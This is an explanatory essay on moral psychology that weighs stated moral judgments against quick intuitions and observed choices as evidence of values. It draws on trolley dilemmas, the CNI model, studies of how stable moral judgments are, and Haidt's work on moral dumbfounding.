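# Whether stated moral judgments or implicit intuitions better reveal human values

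## The question and the terms it needs

Moral psychology is the study of how people think, feel and act in matters of right and wrong. Finding out what a person values is a standing problem in the field because the evidence comes in several forms that often disagree. People say what they think is right, but they also react before they have had time to think, and they act, sometimes against their own interests. Philosophers disagreed about which of these to trust long before anyone ran an experiment. David Hume traced moral judgment to sentiment, and Immanuel Kant tried to refute him with an ethics founded on reason. Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, traces the dispute into psychology, where Lawrence Kohlberg's interviews set the pattern for decades. Kohlberg asked people whether Heinz should steal a drug that might save his dying wife, and studied how they reasoned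 about it. Haidt thinks the verdict usually comes first, quickly and without effort, and the reasoning follows. Economists have mostly preferred to observe what people choose.

A shopper tells a pollster that it is wrong to keep hens in cages, and she flinches when shown a photograph of a cage. At the supermarket she buys the cheapest eggs, which come from caged hens, and at the next election she votes to ban cages. Which of these shows what she values?

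She is a realistic figure. *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap* (Vukina, Oh and Moschini, 2025) cites California, where 61% of voters approved such a ban in 2018 although cage-free eggs made up only 14% of the eggs people consumed. Statewide totals do not show whether the same people did both, but a laboratory experiment can. In *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs* (Paul, Lusk and colleagues, 2019), people chose a snack, with real food and real money. Most of those in the control group who took one made with caged eggs then voted to ban such snacks (about 80%, according to *Experiment on the Divergence in Consumer and Voting Behavior*, another account of the same experiment).

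The shopper spent her own money on the eggs, but her vote for the ban was a real choice too. Vukina and colleagues point out that hen welfare is a public good. She is troubled by the number of hens in cages, which her own carton hardly changes, while a ban changes it for every hen whose eggs are sold in the state. Someone with a single, steady concern for hens could therefore buy the cheap carton and vote for the ban without contradicting herself. This explanation may be too generous to this particular shopper, but it shows how two records of the same person's values can disagree without either being false.

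### Channel and process

Arguments about people like her tend to confuse the channel with the process. The channel is how an observer learns her response: by asking her, by inferring her attitude from some other behaviour (indirect measurement), or by watching what she chooses. The process is what happened in her mind before she responded, which may have been fast and automatic or slow and reflective. Responses observed through any of these channels can result from either kind of process.

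| Channel | Fast and automatic | Slow and reflective |
|---|---|---|
| Asked | She sees the photograph and says at once that it is wrong | She reads about how hens live, thinks for a week and then gives her answer |
| Measured indirectly | She flinches, or takes longer to sort pictures of cages when they share a key with pleasant words | She guesses what the sorting test is for and deliberately slows some of her responses |
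| Observed in choice | She picks up her usual carton without reading the label | She weighs the likely price rise against the hens' suffering and votes for the ban |

When she blurts out that the cage is wrong, she is stating an intuition, so answering a question doesn't guarantee that she has reflected on it. Her vote, after a week of weighing the measure, is as deliberate as anything she might say in an interview. *Implicit?* (Corneille and Hütter, 2020) describes similar laboratory cases. The mere exposure effect, in which people come to like something more simply because they have encountered it before, is regarded as the model case of unreflective evaluation, yet researchers usually detect it by asking people how much they like things. Conversely, people have some voluntary control over their results on speeded sorting tests.

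The word "implicit" adds to the confusion because researchers use it in different senses. In their review of two decades of research on attitudes, Corneille and Hütter found that some use it for whatever an experimenter measures indirectly, others for whatever happens automatically, and others for a theory about mental associations. They propose dropping the word from attitude research. Anthony Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji, two of the psychologists behind the Implicit Association Test (a sorting task that infers attitudes from response times), wrote in 2017 that "implicit" should mean only "indirect", and that indirect does not mean unconscious. They admitted in the same article that they sometimes use it as though it described the mind. "Automatic" is also imprecise, because a reaction can be unintended, effortless, hard to control or outside awareness without being all of these.

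The ambiguity matters when asking whether people's "implicit intuitions" reveal their values. The phrase could refer to quick verdicts, which people can often report, or to differences in response time, which are not verdicts. In the narrow sense, an implicit measure is a test in which researchers infer an evaluation from speed or errors instead of asking for it. "Fast" and "automatic" are clearer words than "implicit" for the process that produces quick verdicts.

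Anyone who builds an AI system from human data has to choose among the cells of this table, knowingly or not. A developer can have people compare pairs of answers and train the system towards the ones they prefer. If those people work quickly, the data will be largely fast stated judgments. A developer can instead log what people click on and buy, or collect the views they reach after discussion. An assistant that learned from the shopper's receipts would keep ordering the cheapest eggs, while one that learned from her answers to the pollster would spend more on eggs than she does. Collecting more data does not remove the need to choose, because more receipts only give a more exact picture of what she buys.

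### Values, intuitions and considered judgments

A value is a lasting concern with what is good or right that guides a person's choices, her judgments of other people and how she explains both. This definition doesn't settle the shopper's case, because such a concern should show in her purchase, her answer and her ballot.

A stated judgment is the answer a person gives when asked what is right, wrong or better. A stated reason is the defence she offers for that judgment. The terms are separate because she may keep the judgment after giving up the reason.

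Haidt defines a moral intuition as a moral judgment that appears suddenly in consciousness, with a feeling of good or bad attached, and without any awareness of having searched for evidence, weighed it or drawn a conclusion. The person may or may not then state it. Haidt does not equate intuition with emotion. He treats both intuition and reasoning as forms of cognition, but reasoning proceeds in steps, at least some of them conscious. By this definition, the shopper's flinch alone is not a moral intuition, since it could be squeamishness about dirt. It is evidence of one only if it comes with some sense that this should not be happening to the hens.

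A person can also hold two conflicting moral judgments at once. When someone reasons her way to a conclusion that conflicts with a strong intuition, Haidt expects her to state the conclusion while the intuition persists implicitly. He calls this a "dual attitude", a term he takes from Timothy Wilson and colleagues. A farmer who has argued himself into thinking that cages are acceptable might say so sincerely and still dislike walking past them.

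A considered judgment, in the philosopher John Rawls's sense, is one that a person still holds after informed and unhurried reflection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls requires that the person be reasonably well informed, not be frightened or upset, and have nothing to gain or lose from the answer. He would also set aside judgments made with hesitation. Some philosophers think this last filter is too strict. If someone with confident far-right commitments felt a faint, uncertain pull towards equality and liberty, the filter would discard the pull and keep the commitments.

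A judgment can be both an intuition and considered, because "intuition" describes how a person reached it and "considered" describes the conditions under which they hold it. If the shopper still holds their instant judgment of the photograph after a month of reading about egg production, it is a considered judgment that began as an intuition. Other considered judgments begin as the conclusion of an argument.

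### The switch and the footbridge

Much of the experimental work on moral judgment uses a small family of invented cases. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, described the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another, with five men working on one and one man on the other. She compared him with a judge facing rioters who will kill five hostages unless the court finds a culprit. The judge can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases one person would die instead of five, yet people say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, and most are appalled at the idea of framing the innocent man.

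In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) gave the decision to a bystander instead of the driver. In the switch dilemma, a trolley is about to kill five people, and the bystander can throw a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people accept diverting the trolley but reject pushing the stranger.

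Both are sacrificial dilemmas, cases in which harming one person would prevent greater harm to several. Psychologists call the answer that minimises total harm "utilitarian", so throwing the switch and pushing the stranger are utilitarian answers. They call the answer that keeps to a rule against harming "deontological". These names come from two families of moral theory: utilitarians judge an act by how much good and harm it does overall, while deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm.

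These labels fit answers much better than they fit the people who give them. Foot wants the tram driver to steer towards the one man, which is the utilitarian answer, but she reaches it through duties. The driver has a duty not to injure the five and a duty not to injure the one, and since he cannot keep both, he should do the least injury he can. The judge would be injuring one person to aid others, and the duty to give aid is in general less strict than the duty not to injure. Thomson also accepts that the driver may turn, and she would let the bystander throw the switch but forbid a surgeon to cut up one healthy visitor to save five patients who need organs. A survey that counted utilitarian answers to the driver's case would group both philosophers with someone who would push the stranger without hesitation.

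The exact wording of the question also matters. Thomson asked people whether the driver in the original case *may* turn the trolley, and everyone she asked said yes. Some said that he *must*, while others would not go that far and were somewhat uneasy about turning it at all. A researcher who asks only whether turning the trolley is permissible will record agreement among people who disagree about whether it is morally required.

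### Four tests

Four tests help decide whether a response reveals a value. A response has a better claim if it predicts what the person does, if they give it again when asked again, if it doesn't change with wording that ought to make no difference, and if they endorse it, meaning they approve of it on reflection. Each test sounds reasonable, but each requires some decision before anyone can apply it.

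Judging a measure of values by how well it predicts behaviour requires deciding which behaviour counts. The shopper's last receipt probably best predicts what she will buy next, but her opinion of cages is probably a better predictor of how she will vote. Calling the purchase her "real" behaviour assumes an answer to the question of which measure is better.

Stability over time looks more neutral, and philosophers use it too. A second encyclopedia entry, also titled *Reflective Equilibrium*, describes Rawls's first step as dropping judgments that are unstable over time or that a person formed in distress. If her answer changes within a week and she has learned nothing new, it is a poor guide to her lasting values. But habits are stable too, including ones that nobody would defend, and some changes of mind are to a person's credit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes versions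 of Rawls's method that allow for something like a moral conversion, after which the person rejects the beliefs she began with. A test that penalized this change would favor people who ignore reasons to reconsider their views.

Anyone applying the wording test has to decide which differences are irrelevant. That is easy when two sentences describe the same outcome, one by counting the people who live and the other by counting those who die. It is harder when the facts of the case change slightly. Thomson describes a variant of the switch dilemma in which the side track loops back towards the five, so that the trolley would reach them from the other side if the body of the one man did not stop it. Some people feel more uneasy about diverting the trolley in this version. Thomson rejects the unease because she thinks an extra bit of track cannot make a major moral difference. A Kantian might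 answer that the man's body has now become the means of saving the others, and that people are uneasy because they sense this. Whether a shift in people's answers between the two versions is noise or moral perception depends on which view is right, and an experiment cannot settle that.

Endorsement conflicts most directly with prediction. When the shopper chooses eggs, her own money is at stake. An economist thinks her purchase is worth recording because she gives something up to make it. Under Rawls's conditions, the same stake is a reason to distrust her choice, because she stands to gain from one answer.

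Reflection can also change the attitudes it is supposed to reveal. Haidt cites experiments in which people temporarily changed their attitudes when they had to look for reasons for them, and he suspects that the standard moral interview, with its repeated probing questions, may not be a valid measure of what people believe. If he is right, an interviewer who asks the shopper to think hard about hens and then writes down what she endorses may be recording a view that the interview produced. A defender of reflection can accept the finding and reply that a view which changes under questioning was never a settled value.

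Each test fits a different idea of what a value is. Someone who thinks of a value as a disposition to act will look first at prediction and stability, while someone who thinks of it as a commitment a person would stand by will look first at endorsement. Suppose the shopper has bought the cheapest eggs every week for twenty years and regrets it whenever the subject comes up. Her buying is highly predictable and stable, but she disowns it. Her ballot is a single act that does little to predict what she will do next Saturday, but she would defend it to anyone who asked.

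## What a stated moral answer measures and how stable it is

Two different attitudes can lead someone to the utilitarian answer that it would be right to push the stranger off the footbridge. She may put five lives above one, which is the natural reading, or she may just have little aversion to pushing someone off a bridge.

*Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) uses psychopathy, a personality trait that includes callousness towards other people, to illustrate the problem. People who score high on it give more utilitarian answers to trolley problems than people who score low. Gawronski and Ng doubt that this is because high scorers care more about everyone's wellbeing. It seems more likely that they care less about causing harm.

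A deontological answer is ambiguous too, because in the standard cases following the rule also means doing nothing. Two people might both refuse to push the man off the footbridge, one because she thinks human life must be protected and the other because he just prefers not to act. Gawronski and Ng change the story so that the man is already falling, and his body will stop the trolley unless somebody grabs his arm. The first person should now want to grab him, while the second will still do nothing.

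The strangeness of the stories may also affect the answers. Körner and Deutsch (2022), in *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life*, cite research in which the trolley dilemma amused about a third of participants and the footbridge dilemma about two thirds. They also cite evidence that people are less willing to break a moral rule when the options and their results seem implausible. They acknowledge that this doesn't show which answers are distorted, since a dilemma has no correct answer. They therefore wrote dilemmas based on real events. In one, set in 2007, the head of a French medical agency must decide whether to try out a new criterion of death that would provide many more organs for transplant but deprive a few patients of their chance of resuscitation. In two studies with 789 participants altogether, people found the new dilemmas more realistic, less absurd and more engaging than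 the usual ones. But even in a realistic dilemma, a choice to sacrifice one person to save many may reflect either concern for the many or indifference to the one.

### The CNI model

To separate these influences, researchers have to vary them independently. Bertram Gawronski and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (2017). Their CNI model is named after the three things it measures: sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms, and a general preference for inaction. Every dilemma comes in four versions. A norm forbids the action in two of them and requires it in the other two. Within each pair, acting does more good than harm in one version and more harm than good in the other.

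One set of four is about a hospital director in a developing country. A foreign student with an immune deficiency has caught a rare, highly contagious virus.

| Version | What the director could do | What the virus does to others | Consequences favour | The norm favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give her a drug that stops the virus spreading but will kill her | Kills children and old people | Acting | Not acting |
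| 2 | Give her the same drug | Causes severe stomach cramps | Not acting | Not acting |
| 3 | Take her out of quarantine for treatment at home, without which she will die, at considerable risk of spreading the virus | Causes severe stomach cramps | Acting | Acting |
| 4 | Take her out of quarantine in the same way | Kills children and old people | Not acting | Acting |

The switch and footbridge dilemmas both have the structure of version 1, so a study that uses only trolley problems covers a quarter of the cases in this table.

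The model has three parameters, each between 0 and 1. C is the probability that an answer follows the balance of benefits and costs. N is the probability that an answer follows the norm, given that it does not follow the consequences. I is the probability that the person chooses inaction when she follows neither, so a value above 0.5 means that she leans towards doing nothing. Liu and Liao (2021), in *CAN Algorithm*, set out the equations, with p1 to p4 standing for the share of answers in favour of acting in versions 1 to 4:

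p1 = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

p2 = (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

p3 = C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

p4 = (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

Each equation adds up the ways someone could come to favour acting. In version 1 acting has the better consequences, so all the answers that follow consequences favour it, which gives C. The answers that follow the norm are all against acting, so they add nothing. The remaining share, (1 − C)(1 − N), follows neither, and a fraction 1 − I of those answers favour acting.

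Suppose a person has C = 0.3, N = 0.5 and I = 0.6. The share of her answers that follow neither consequences nor norms is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and four tenths of these favour acting, which comes to 0.14. Her rates of action are then:

- version 1: 0.30 + 0.14 = 0.44
- version 2: 0.14
- version 3: 0.30 + 0.35 + 0.14 = 0.79
- version 4: 0.35 + 0.14 = 0.49

A researcher sees only these four rates and has to calculate C, N and I from them. Between versions 1 and 2 the norm stays the same and the consequences change, so the difference gives C: 0.44 − 0.14 = 0.30. Versions 3 and 4 give the same result. The consequences favour inaction in both versions 2 and 4, but the norm favours action only in version 4, so N = (p4 − p2) / (1 − C) = 0.35 / 0.7 = 0.5. Then I = 1 − p2 / [(1 − C)(1 − N)] = 1 − 0.14 / 0.35 = 0.6.

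In real data, p1 − p2 rarely equals p3 − p4 exactly, so researchers use software to find the three values that make the observed answers most probable. They then test how far the predicted rates are from the observed ones. Gawronski and Ng report an adequate fit in all but a few studies.

Someone who favours acting 44% of the time whatever the story says has the same p1 as this person, so the two would get the same score on a set of trolley problems. The extra versions would show that the second person's C and N are both zero.

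Gawronski and Ng reviewed 67 studies that used the model, with 16,532 participants. People higher in psychopathy scored lower on all three parameters. They were therefore less responsive to the greater good, even though they give more utilitarian answers to trolley problems. They give those answers because they are less sensitive to norms against harm and more willing to act. This is probably the clearest evidence that counting utilitarian answers can mislead us about what people care about.

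The switch and footbridge trolley dilemmas also measure somewhat different things. Gawronski and Ng reanalysed 702 Polish participants' answers to the CNI dilemmas and both trolley dilemmas. Sensitivity to consequences better predicted answers to the switch dilemma, while sensitivity to norms better predicted answers to the footbridge dilemma. A general preference for inaction made a detectable difference only to footbridge answers.

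### Objections to the model

Baron and Goodwin (2021), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, are the CNI model's most persistent critics. They agree that a change in dilemma answers could come from concern about the numbers, the rule, or both, but they do not think the model separates these successfully. Gawronski helped create the model, so his and Ng's account of the dispute comes from one side, although they concede several points.

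One complaint is that participants often don't see the dilemmas as the researchers do. They may disagree about which option has the better consequences, or about what the norm requires. Gawronski and Ng reply that C and N only describe patterns of answers, not what anyone was thinking. A person's answers can vary with the good and bad consequences even if she never weighed them. The model's defenders did check whether the answers to each set of four dilemmas changed with consequences and norms as intended. In one scenario, about an abduction, the answers didn't change with the norm as intended. They recommend dropping it, which leaves 11 scenarios and 44 dilemmas.

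This reply protects the model, but if C is only a pattern in a person's answers, a high C does not show that she values the general welfare. It does rule out some other explanations of her utilitarian answers, such as a general readiness to act.

Liu and Liao object to the order of the parameters. In the equations, norms affect a response only when consequences have not already determined it. Liu and Liao read this as a claim about the order in which people think, and they find it implausible because someone who settled the consequences first would never feel torn. Gawronski and Ng deny that the order describes thinking, but they accept that it is arbitrary and that a different order can change the numbers. In the worked example, putting norms first changes N from 0.5 to 0.35 and C from 0.3 to 0.46, though the four rates of action are the same. The model then describes this person as mainly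 a follower of consequences instead of mainly a follower of norms.

Gawronski and Ng answer that when researchers reanalysed the original 2017 data with norms first, every result held up. Those results are comparisons between people, such as whether men or women have the higher N. The reanalysis does not show that a person cares more about norms than about consequences just because her N is larger than her C. Liu and Liao's alternative avoids the ordering by averaging simple differences between the four rates. It gives the person in the example 0.30 for consequences and 0.35 for norms. Scores calculated this way tend to correlate with one another, so researchers have to correct for the overlap.

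Baron and Goodwin also object that the model depends on what they call "perverse" responses, which go against both the consequences and the norm. Examples are giving the drug in version 2, where both favour leaving the student alone, and refusing help in version 3, where both favour helping her. Gawronski and Ng dislike the word because it puts the scientist's moral opinion above the participant's, and they point out that such answers have ordinary explanations. Some people think harm done by acting is worse than harm done by standing by, and a few may care about neither the consequences nor the norm.

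They grant the mathematical part of the objection, which follows from the equations. The rate of acting in version 2 plus the rate of *not* acting in version 3 equals (1 − C)(1 − N), the share of answers that follow neither principle. In the example that share is 0.14 + 0.21 = 0.35, and I is the proportion of it that consists of inaction, or 0.21 / 0.35 = 0.6. If a participant never goes against both principles, I cannot be calculated for that person. Most people probably give few such answers, which may be one reason why I is the least dependable of the three parameters.

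The remaining dispute is whether one N can cover both norms that forbid action and norms that require it. "Do not kill" may weigh more with people than "save a life". Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer tested this by letting participants skip dilemmas, and found that the two kinds of norm did differ in strength, but that norms requiring action unexpectedly had the greater influence. Gawronski and Ng suspect that the option to skip distorted the results, since 74% of the skipped dilemmas were ones in which consequences and norms conflict. They still think the general worry is justified, and say they are working on a statistical method that does not assume the two kinds of norm are equally strong.

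### "Is it acceptable?" and "Would you do it?"

A pollster could ask the shopper whether it is acceptable to buy eggs from caged hens, or whether she would buy them. Only her answer to the first question would be a moral judgment. Researchers have asked both kinds of question about dilemmas, but most studies of trolley problems include only one.

The few trolley studies that compared the two found inconsistent differences. With the CNI model the difference is more regular. Gawronski and Ng combined the available studies and expressed the effect of asking "would you do it?" instead of "is it acceptable?" as a correlation, where 0.10 counts as small and 0.30 as medium:

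| Parameter | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| C (consequences) | 0.005 | −0.087 to 0.098 |
| N (norms) | −0.150 | −0.234 to −0.064 |
| I (inaction) | 0.215 | 0.094 to 0.330 |

When people say what they would do, they respond less to norms and are more reluctant to act than when they judge what is acceptable. They respond to consequences about equally in both cases.

Trolley problems tend to hide this because less regard for the norm makes people more willing to push the stranger, while more reluctance to act makes them less willing. Suppose the person in the worked example moves from N = 0.5 and I = 0.6 to N = 0.4 and I = 0.67 when the question changes. Her rate of action in version 1 stays at 0.44, so a researcher who used only trolley problems would conclude that the question makes no difference. In version 4, where the norm requires her to act, her rate falls from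 0.49 to 0.42.

Gawronski and Ng tentatively suggest that asking whether an act is acceptable in the abstract brings moral standards to mind, while imagining oneself in the situation makes people more reluctant to act at all. Neither question is neutral, and asking "would you do it?" is no substitute for observing what people do, since the evidence that dilemma answers predict conduct is mixed.

### The same question a week later

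Psychologists usually measure the stability of answers over time with a test-retest correlation. Gawronski and Ng describe a study of 195 American online workers in which the correlations over a month were 0.81 for sensitivity to consequences (C), 0.84 for sensitivity to moral norms (N) and 0.41 for general preference for inaction (I).

The low figure for I partly reflects a noisy scale. The answers that make up I did not agree well with one another even within a single session. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of such agreement (maximum 1), was 0.53 for I the first time and 0.37 the second, compared with 0.69 to 0.78 for C and N. With that much noise, I scores could not correlate highly a month apart even if people's reluctance to act were stable, so the low figure doesn't show that this reluctance changes.

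C and N summarize many answers, so chance variation in single answers partly cancels out. How often people give the same verdict on a particular case is a separate question. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave an online sample, nearly all from the United Kingdom, the same six sacrificial dilemmas twice, 6–8 days apart. In every dilemma, one person's death would save five. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "Definitely should do it" to "Definitely should not do it", with "Neither" in the middle. The dilemmas came in the same order each time, but the researchers changed the characters' names so that people would be less likely to remember having read them. Of the 461 people recruited, 288 completed both rounds and passed the attention checks.

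The overall test-retest correlation was 0.66, the same as in the only earlier study to address the question directly. Psychologists often treat 0.70 as adequate, but Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that this is a convention, and that a correlation doesn't show philosophers whether people contradicted themselves. So they also counted changes, and in their summary of the study, *How stable are moral judgments* (2022), they report that 49% of ratings moved at least one point on the scale. Most of those moves were changes of degree. In 14% of cases, the person's verdict changed between rounds, because they crossed to the other side of the scale or moved onto or off the midpoint.

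Half of all ratings changed, but only about one verdict in seven did. The smaller figure is more informative about what a person values, since moving from "definitely" to "probably" is hardly a change of values.

Judgments about ordinary moral statements are not clearly more stable than judgments about dilemmas, though people may contradict themselves on dilemmas because both options are horrible. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compared their result with published figures for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks how far people agree with general statements about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The correlations for its five scales ran from 0.68 to 0.82 in one study and from 0.46 to 0.75 in another. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) compared dilemmas and two questionnaires in a single study and found all three about equally stable.

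Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong called their participants back for a third round to test whether they had thought about the cases during the week and changed their minds for a reason, which would not count against their judgments. They found no evidence that reasons explained the changes. Rehren's comparison of dilemmas and questionnaires led to a similar conclusion. Growing confidence does not explain the changes either. If people had simply become surer of their views, most ratings that changed but stayed on the same side of the midpoint should have moved towards the ends of the scale. Only 45% did (95% confidence interval 40–50%).

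Some of the 14% may be measurement error, since a person might misread a sentence or click on the wrong number. The paper states that its findings bear on real moral judgment only if error is not the explanation.

### Who should get the kidney?

Asking a person the same question twice can show that she changed her answer, but it takes many rounds to show whether she has settled on the new one or is going back and forth. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive a single available kidney, and repeated the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks. On the controversial cases, people departed from their usual answer around 10–18% of the time on average (±14–15%). The wide spread suggests that many people hardly wavered while others wavered a lot. Participants changed their answers more often when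 they found the decision difficult and when they took longer over it.

Each of those studies had fewer than 50 participants. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They described each imaginary patient by eight features, including the years of life a transplant would add, time on the waiting list, number of dependent children, drinking habits and past violent crimes. In each session participants compared 60 pairs of patients. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the order of the features and the side of the screen each patient appeared on so that participants would not recognise the repeats. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 132 completed all five sessions. The results come from the 404 who completed at least three.

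The repeated pairs differed in difficulty. In the easiest, seven of the eight features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the most evenly balanced, four features favoured each patient. For each pair, the researchers measured how often a person departed from her own most frequent answer. The average rate ranged from 6% to 20% across the pairs and was lowest for the easy ones.

This measure cannot exceed 50%, because a person who departed from her usual answer more than half the time would have a different usual answer. Someone who tossed a coin every time would score about 34% on average over six presentations and about 38% over ten. The 20% score on the least stable pair is therefore more than half the random score, while the score on the easiest pair is far below the random score.

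To separate changes of mind from noise, Keswani and colleagues looked at how each person seemed to be deciding. They fitted a statistical model to her choices in each session, which estimated how much weight she gave to each feature, and then checked whether the models from different sessions would choose the same patients. Agreement declined slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). They then split the participants at the median on both measures:

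| | Steady weights | Shifting weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Steady answers** | 147 people | 49 people |
| **Shifting answers** | 55 people | 153 people |

The people with steady answers tended to simplify over time, relying more and more on the features that mattered most to them. Those with shifting answers but steady weights took many features into account throughout, which may be why they were inconsistent on close cases. The 153 people whose answers shifted and whose weights changed considerably from session to session answered faster than the 55, and Keswani and colleagues think some of their choices may have been close to arbitrary. When a neural network was trained on a person's own choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the steadiest one.

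None of this shows which participants had changed their minds. A participant who relied on fewer features by the fifth session may have worked out what she cares about, or she may have been tired, and her choices would look the same either way. Keswani and colleagues say that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right, even when researchers collect them over weeks, and they recommend asking people why they changed. They also note that their participants were laypeople deciding imaginary cases over a period of days. Transplant doctors might behave differently, and larger changes could take months or years.

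People change their answers more often on hard pairs than on easy ones, which suggests that the changes are not all slips of the finger, since slips should be about equally common on both. The changes cluster where a person's own priorities are nearly balanced, and there a small shift in attention or mood is enough to change the answer.

### Wording and order

In the week-apart study, people changed their verdicts even though only the names in the wording had changed. Changing more of the wording could make verdicts even less stable. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong note that several philosophers and psychologists have taken these effects of wording, called framing effects, as proof that many moral judgments are unreliable. If someone's verdict on an act depends on whether the description gives the number of people who survive or the number who die,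 at least one of her verdicts must be wrong.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that earlier experiments on moral framing gave each wording to a different group of people, which makes it hard to tell how many people would change their answer if the wording changed. Suppose that 70% of one group accept an act, and 50% of another group accept it when it is described differently. At least 20% of people would change their answer if they read both descriptions, but the share could be as high as 80%, because switches from yes to no and from no to yes cancel out in the totals. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore gave both versions to the same people for four types of framing effect.

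But that design needs a baseline, because about 14% of verdicts changed over a week with no rewording. If 20% of people gave a different verdict on the second version of a story, most of them might have done so anyway, and only the excess would be evidence of framing. Boerstler and colleagues changed only the order of presentation between sessions, so their 10–18% includes any effect of order, along with every other source of inconsistency.

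Some effects of wording are reasonable. Gawronski and Ng describe four experiments in which participants were less sensitive to consequences when they were told that outcomes "might" happen than when they were told that outcomes "will" happen. A benefit that may never arrive is worth less than a certain one, so ignoring the difference would be a mistake.

Contradictions are also weaker evidence against moral judgment than they first appear. When somebody gives two incompatible verdicts, one of them may still be right. If every one of the 14% in the week-apart study counts as a contradiction, then at least 7% of all the answers were wrong. The real figure could be much higher, because people can be consistently mistaken, but inconsistency is not evidence of that. Few people would stop trusting their eyesight on learning that it misleads them 7% of the time, and it would be odd to hold moral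 judgment to a higher standard than perception.

Judging by these numbers, the effects of instability and framing are too small to discredit stated judgments in general, but they are a good reason to distrust a single answer to a close case, which is what most surveys collect. Repeating the question helps. Someone who chooses Patient A six times and Patient B four times may be torn between strong considerations on each side, but a single answer would have looked like a firm preference.

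## Whether people's reasons explain their moral judgments

Someone can give the same verdict every time a researcher asks and still be mistaken about why she gives it. Suppose the shopper says that cages are wrong because they make hens ill, and a vet then convinces her that the caged hens on one farm are healthy. If she still thinks those cages are wrong, her verdict did not depend on illness alone, and may not have depended on it at all. An interviewer who recorded only her first reason would misunderstand what she cares about.

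### The social intuitionist model

Haidt thinks people usually reach a moral verdict before they reason about it. His social intuitionist model builds on this view and adds that people reason mostly to influence others. The model has six links, and he treats the first four as its core.

| Link | What happens | Can it change a verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intuitive judgment | An intuition produces a verdict at once | It supplies the first verdict |
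| 2. Post hoc reasoning | The person looks for arguments to support that verdict | No |
| 3. Reasoned persuasion | She gives her arguments to someone else | Yes, the other person's |
| 4. Social persuasion | Someone else learns what her verdict is | Yes, the other person's, without any argument |
| 5. Reasoned judgment | She reasons her way past her own intuition | Yes, her own, but rarely |
| 6. Private reflection | Thinking about the case gives her a new, conflicting intuition | Yes, her own, but not often |

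The shopper sees the photograph and feels that the cage is wrong (link 1). Her brother asks why, so she looks for arguments (link 2) and tells him that the hens cannot spread their wings. Haidt expects that if this persuades her brother, it will do so by making him picture the hen and feel something himself (link 3). He might also agree just because his sister disapproves of the cage and he is fond of her (link 4). Later, on his own, he might notice that he would never keep a dog like that and conclude that he has to object to the cages too (link 5), or he might imagine being the hen (link 6).

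Reasoning can therefore change a verdict through links 3, 5 and 6. Haidt expects link 5 to matter mainly when the intuition is weak and the person has attention to spare. In link 6, the verdict changes largely because of a new intuition, though he allows that a person with competing intuitions may choose between them by applying a principle. Rationalists think that reasoning normally produces the verdict, and Haidt disagrees with them mostly about how often private reasoning determines it.

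He offers the model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact, because much of his evidence comes from outside moral psychology. For link 2 he cites an experiment in which students with strong opinions about the death penalty read research on both sides, accepted the findings that supported their views and criticized the rest. For link 4 he cites one in which people who expected to discuss an issue with a partner shifted their opinions towards the partner's before the discussion started. These experiments show that people defend their opinions and adjust them towards those of people they expect to talk to, but not how the students first formed their views on the death penalty.

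Surveys of what people believe also leave open whether reasons produce moral judgments. Elliot Turiel and colleagues found that people who thought life begins at conception generally opposed abortion, while people who thought it begins later generally did not. Turiel's group took this to show that moral verdicts depend on factual beliefs. Haidt replies that a gut feeling against abortion could instead lead people to believe that life begins early. To separate the two explanations, a researcher can try to remove people's reasons and see whether they keep the same verdict.

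### Julie and Mark

In *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) tried this with about 30 students at the University of Virginia, telling each of them three stories. One was Kohlberg's story of Heinz and the drug. In another, a woman who works in a pathology lab cooks and eats a piece of a donated corpse. The third was about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday who decide to have sex. They use two forms of contraception and enjoy the sex. They decide not to do it again and keep it secret, and the secret makes them feel closer.

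The researchers also dipped a sterilised cockroach in juice and asked the students to drink it, and asked them to sell their souls to the experimenter for two dollars, on a form stating that it was not a binding contract. According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, they expected the students to weigh pros and cons in the Heinz story, and to react strongly to the other tasks without being able to explain why. The interviewer argued against whatever a student answered.

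"Moral dumbfounding" is their name for stubbornly holding on to a judgment, with some puzzlement, after running out of reasons for it. Two students said something like "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong" about Heinz, and 23 did so about Julie and Mark. In an interview with Sommers (2005), Haidt said that this flustered some of them, while others were "comfortably dumbfounded", a phrase he credited to Scott Murphy, the honours student who ran the experiment. Haidt concluded that knowing something is wrong and explaining why are completely separate processes.

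He and Björklund later described a second study, in which half the students had to do an attention task at the same time. *Moral Dumbfounding*, a set of university course notes, quotes their summary: the extra task increased dumbfounding but did not change the verdicts or make people easier to persuade. If that result is sound, it is good evidence for link 2, because the distraction made it harder to find reasons without changing the verdicts. But the 2000 report does not include the study, and the report never went through peer review.

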